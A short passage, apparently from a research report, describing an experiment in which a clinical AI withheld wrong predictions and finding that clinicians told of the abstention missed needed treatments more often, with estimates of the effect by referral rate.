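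The experiment strongly favored abstention because it used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. For conditions where the system would abstain, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions. Withholding those predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained failed to give needed treatment significantly more often than clinicians working without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice.

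This effect would be larger in groups with higher referral rates. If abstention raised missed treatments by 5 percentage points among referred cases, it would raise them by 2.9 points overall in a group with the 58.6% referral rate of the older survey respondents, and by 0.2 points in a group with the 3.5% rate of the youngest.
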